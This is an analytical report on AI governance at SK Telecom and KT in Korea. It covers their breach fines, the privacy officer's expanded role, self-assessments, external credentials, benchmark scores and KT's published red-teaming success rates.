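SK Telecom sued to cancel its fine on 19 January 2026, one day before the deadline and three days before it launched "Good AI". Seoul Shinmun's *SKT, ‘개인정보 유출’ 과징금 1300억원 취소소송* (2026) reports that the company wanted credit for committing 1.2 trillion won to compensation and better security, and for the lack of financial losses among its customers.

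SK Telecom also argued that the fine was unfair compared with earlier ones. Google had paid about 69.2 billion won for deliberately collecting data without consent, while SK Telecom was the victim of a crime. LG Uplus had paid about 6.8 billion won for an earlier leak, because the PIPC based that fine on the revenue of one customer system rather than the whole mobile business, as 심 reports. The PIPC's chair promised to defend the fine, according to Lee's *Korea privacy chief vows to fight SK Telecom suit* (2026). It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

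The KT decision gives SK Telecom another argument, since KT's customers did lose money and KT still received the lower rating. According to 안, the PIPC responds that far fewer people were affected, no authentication keys leaked and KT compensated its customers quickly.

On 30 January SK Telecom also rejected a mediator's proposal to give each of 58 complainants a 50,000 won discount and 50,000 won in loyalty points. Had it accepted, it would have had to offer the same to everyone affected, at a total cost of about 2.3 trillion won, according to Seoul Shinmun's *SKT, ‘해킹 피해자에 1인당 10만원씩 보상’ 조정안 불수용* (2026). SK Telecom said it had already compensated customers voluntarily and improved its security.

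That month, SK Telecom had a strong financial reason to show that it took customers' data seriously, and it was already using its security spending as a legal argument. The press reports do not mention AI governance as part of its case. This is too little evidence to attribute the "Good AI" campaign to the lawsuit, especially since the start of the AI Basic Act explains the campaign's date.

In response to its breach, KT merged the security functions of its IT and network divisions into one information security office on 31 March 2026. It hired Lee Sang-woon, who had spent more than 30 years in security and financial IT at the Korea Financial Telecommunications and Clearings Institute, to lead the office. The Asia Business Daily reports that KT wanted to regain the market's trust. The merger was sensible because the hackers had exploited network equipment that a security team concerned only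 with IT could miss. However, the office's purpose is to keep intruders out of KT's systems, which does not include testing what KT's language models can do.

### Did the breach put AI governance under the privacy officer?

The regulator's findings explain why SK Telecom gave its CPO more power. The PIPC found that the CPO did not know how the hacked infrastructure handled personal data, so his oversight of it was "effectively nonexistent", in Asia Business Daily's words. The PIPC's chair said the CPO's limited role had contributed to the breach, according to the newspaper's *Personal Information Commission Holds Plenary Session on the 27th*. In August 2025 the PIPC ordered SK Telecom to change its governance so that the CPO could oversee personal data across the company.

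Four months later SK Telecom put the CPO in charge of AI governance too. The company said it did this to link AI governance with users' privacy, and did not mention the breach or the order in its announcement.

The order did not require this. Many AI services use customer data, so the CPO would have needed a say in reviewing them, but SK Telecom could have left the rest of AI governance elsewhere. It also made him responsible for subjects such as bias and harmful answers, which often don't involve personal data.

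Cha, the CPO, may also have been chosen simply because the AI governance team needed a new head and he already knew the subject. Jeong, who had overseen the team, became chief executive in 2025. In October 2025, two months before formally taking over, Cha presented T.H.E. AI and the portal to visiting UN officials, according to Asia Business Daily's *Introduction and Discussion of SK Telecom's Proprietary AI Governance Principles* (2025).

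Most likely, Jeong's promotion left a gap and the breach had made the CPO's office a natural choice to fill it, but only the order about personal data is documented. The dates alone cannot show that the breach was the main reason for the AI decision, though an internal memo or a statement from SK Telecom could.

KT's experience suggests that a breach does not have to lead a company to give AI review to its CPO. The PIPC also ordered KT to clarify its CPO's role, but there is no sign that KT moved the RAIC's work to the CPO. KT already had a separate centre and a CRAIO, so it had less need to assign AI review to another officer.

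The law has since strengthened the CPO's position. A February 2026 amendment raises the maximum fine for serious or repeated breaches to 10% of revenue, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The law firm Hwawoo dates the change to 11 September 2026 in *기타정책동향* (2026) and adds that larger companies now need a board resolution to change their CPO and must notify the PIPC.

The rule almost certainly covers SK Telecom. If so, the board should have voted on Kim Do-yeop's appointment as CPO in December 2026, and a privacy law would give SK Telecom's head of AI governance some protection against being quietly replaced after an unwelcome decision. KT has not disclosed any equivalent protection for its CRAIO.

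But the same amendment worsens the imbalance between the CPO's two jobs. SK Telecom could now be fined up to a tenth of its revenue for a mistake with personal data, while it would probably face no fine for missing a dangerous capability in a model, unless the model broke some other law.

### KT's rating of itself

KT's best-known rating for responsible AI is a self-assessment based on the Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap, which GSMA introduced in 2024. An operator uses an online questionnaire to decide which of four levels (Foundation, Evolving, Performing or Advanced) it has reached in five areas, including its vision, operating model and technical controls. GSMA designed the tool "solely for internal use" but later published an article about KT's results.

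In the article, GSMA reports that KT has moved from Performing to Advanced "in key areas". KT gave itself the top level for ethical principles, executive leadership and regulatory alignment. It rated its risk strategy and its software tools for responsible AI one level lower. Bae said that KT still needed better automatic monitoring to reach the top level for control. KT therefore rated itself lower on managing risks, which matters more for frontier risk than having principles and leaders.

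Bae said that KT had used evaluators from several teams to keep the assessment objective and fair. This could stop one team from overrating its own work, but all the evaluators worked for KT. A product manager who had never seen a dangerous-capability test might reasonably tick "Advanced" for a process that did not include one.

The assessment seems to have been worthwhile as an internal exercise. It led KT to make AI ethics training compulsory for all staff, after about 5,300 employees had taken it by August 2025. It also prompted the RAIC to work with the procurement office on KT's relations with its partners. KT deserves credit for admitting its weaker ratings in the interview. But GSMA did not inspect the company, and repeating the "Advanced" rating as though it had would be misleading.

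Bae rejected the idea that the centre was a "compliance exercise". In the same interview she said that KT's practices help protect the company from regulatory, reputational and operational risks, and that customers adopt its AI more readily when they trust it. She can be right on both points, because a centre that prevents harm also prevents fines and bad publicity. Her answers do not show what KT would do if a safety problem was expensive to fix and unlikely to become public.

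### A certificate, a prize and meetings at the UN

KT's only outside AI credential for a particular model is the CAT 2.0 reliability certificate, awarded to Mi:dm 2.0 Base by the Telecommunications Technology Association. Asia Business Daily reports that it was the first Korean model to receive the certificate. This is better evidence than a self-rating because another organisation made the decision. But the article does not describe the criteria, so it is unclear whether the assessors tried to make the model misbehave or mainly checked documents. The certificate does not cover Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro, which has about ten times as many parameters.

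SK Telecom won the Digital Platform Government Chairman's Award at the Asia AI Awards in December 2024. The Asia Business Daily reports that the prize recognised the company's leading role in establishing a responsible AI governance system, and mentions the T.H.E. AI principles, the new governance organisation and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The newspaper does not explain how the judges chose the winner. The judges could not have considered how well SK Telecom reviews its AI services on the portal, which opened nine months after the award, or how it handled the release of A.X K1, more than a year after the award.

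The meetings with UN bodies are weaker evidence still. In October 2025 SK Telecom announced that Tim Engelhardt of the UN human rights office and other officials had visited its headquarters, where Cha explained the company's AI governance and they discussed human rights. KT spoke at two UN events in Geneva in July 2026. At one, a session on human rights, it offered to work with the UN on systems to prevent and monitor AI harm, according to Asia Business Daily. Both companies described their own work, and the reports mention no UN assessment of it.

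Such meetings can still be useful. A human rights officer may ask a question that nobody inside the company has thought of, and a company may be embarrassed to break a promise it made at the UN. SK Telecom said after its meeting that it wanted an AI ecosystem in line with the UN's principles on business and human rights, so an outsider could now ask which of its AI services it has checked against those principles.

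### What an independent benchmark measured

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit, has assessed both companies in its Digital Inclusion Benchmark, which covers 200 technology companies. According to DigitalToday, SK Telecom announced in early February 2026 that it had scored 57.1 points and ranked sixth, the best result in Asia. KT ranked 67th in the 2023 edition with 40.6 points out of 100, according to the Alliance. The two scores are not comparable because the Alliance changed its method between the assessments.

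The benchmark is independent, but it mostly concerns other subjects, such as access for disabled people, digital skills and greenhouse gas emissions. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Methodology for the 2026 Digital Inclusion Benchmark* (2024) sets out 33 indicators, of which one is ethical AI. A company earns credit on that indicator if it

- has AI principles for the whole group,
- commits to follow regional or international AI principles,
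- includes respect for human rights in its own principles,
- assesses the effects on human rights of the AI it develops or uses, and
- discloses how it governs AI.

Only the fourth of the five items requires more than publishing suitable documents. None of them covers whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities or has ever stopped a release. SK Telecom came sixth overall, but its announcement does not give its score on the ethical AI indicator, which could have been good or poor.

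The assessors use only public information. This makes companies more open, but it also rewards those that are good at writing reports. For example, an operator that published a page of principles without testing its models would score higher than one that tested thoroughly but disclosed nothing.

A company can score well on the cybersecurity indicator without having good security in practice. The indicator is based on whether the company has a policy, a responsible senior executive, a committee, a document on how it manages security, a response team and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. An operator could have all six and still leave 26 million authentication keys unencrypted. According to DigitalToday's report, SK Telecom scored consistently well in several areas, including "digital use", which covers cybersecurity and personal data. SK Telecom announced the result about five months after the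 PIPC called its failings very serious. Some of the documents the assessors read may have been older than the breach, which would partly explain the result.

The World Benchmarking Alliance ranked KT 16th of the 200 companies in the social part of the 2023 edition, far above KT's overall place. KT scored 11 points out of 20 and SK Telecom 10. On acting ethically, KT scored only one point out of four and SK Telecom two. In the newer methodology, that heading covers personal data, tax, bribery and lobbying, so it does not measure AI safety either.

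SK Telecom can also cite the government's August 2026 evaluation of sovereign models, in which it came first with 70.6 points, just ahead of the Korean developer Upstage with 69.9, as Kim (2026) reports for Edaily. But the evaluation compared models, not the companies' review procedures, and safety was only a small part of it.

The PIPC's investigations remain the most thorough outside examination of either company. Its staff did not have to rely on KT's account, and forensic work proved it false. According to Chambers, regulators have also begun to judge whether a company's governance works in practice instead of whether it exists on paper. An AI inspector with similar powers could compare KT's rule on delaying risky launches with its launch records, or check how SK Telecom's staff had answered the portal's questions. Parliament has less access. KT refused, for example, to give Lee Hoon-ki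 details of its Microsoft contract.

### Evidence that the work goes beyond compliance

KT's technical report is the best evidence that these bodies exist for more than satisfying regulators and protecting the company's image. It discloses that more than a third of deliberate attacks on Mi:dm 2.0 Base succeeded, as did more than half of those on the Mini version, though no law required KT to reveal this. A company concerned only with its reputation would have published the good refusal rate and left out the red-teaming results.

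KT was selective about what it showed a wider audience. Digital Today reports that KT's January 2026 announcement cited its guardrail's score of 97 on a Korean ethics benchmark. Asia Business Daily's article on the same announcement mentions the guardrail and the certificate, but not the attack success rates. Few customers will read the technical report, so the bad figures in it probably did KT little harm. But researchers can use them to check whether the next Mi:dm is safer, which they cannot do for A.X K1.

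KT also let other developers download the guardrail for free. KT may hope to benefit, since it wants to sell AI to companies and public bodies that worry about safety. But small developers can use the guardrail without buying anything from KT, and this makes their users safer regardless of KT's motive.

Compliance can also prevent serious harm. If SK Telecom had installed the 2016 patch and encrypted its SIM keys, the hackers would have found it much harder to get in, and the data they stole would have been less useful. Compliance departments are good at enforcing routine measures like these.

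Some of these security measures also matter for frontier risk. Suppose SK Telecom found that a future A.X model was very good at hacking and decided not to release it. That would protect the public only if nobody could steal the weights. Hackers were inside SK Telecom's network for more than three and a half years before they took the customer data, and they might have copied a model file just as easily. Access controls, security updates and complete logs would make such a theft harder to carry out and easier to detect. The privacy regulator has already ordered SK Telecom and KT to improve their safeguards, but only where they protect personal data. A dangerous model's file might contain none, so the companies would have to extend the same protection to it themselves.
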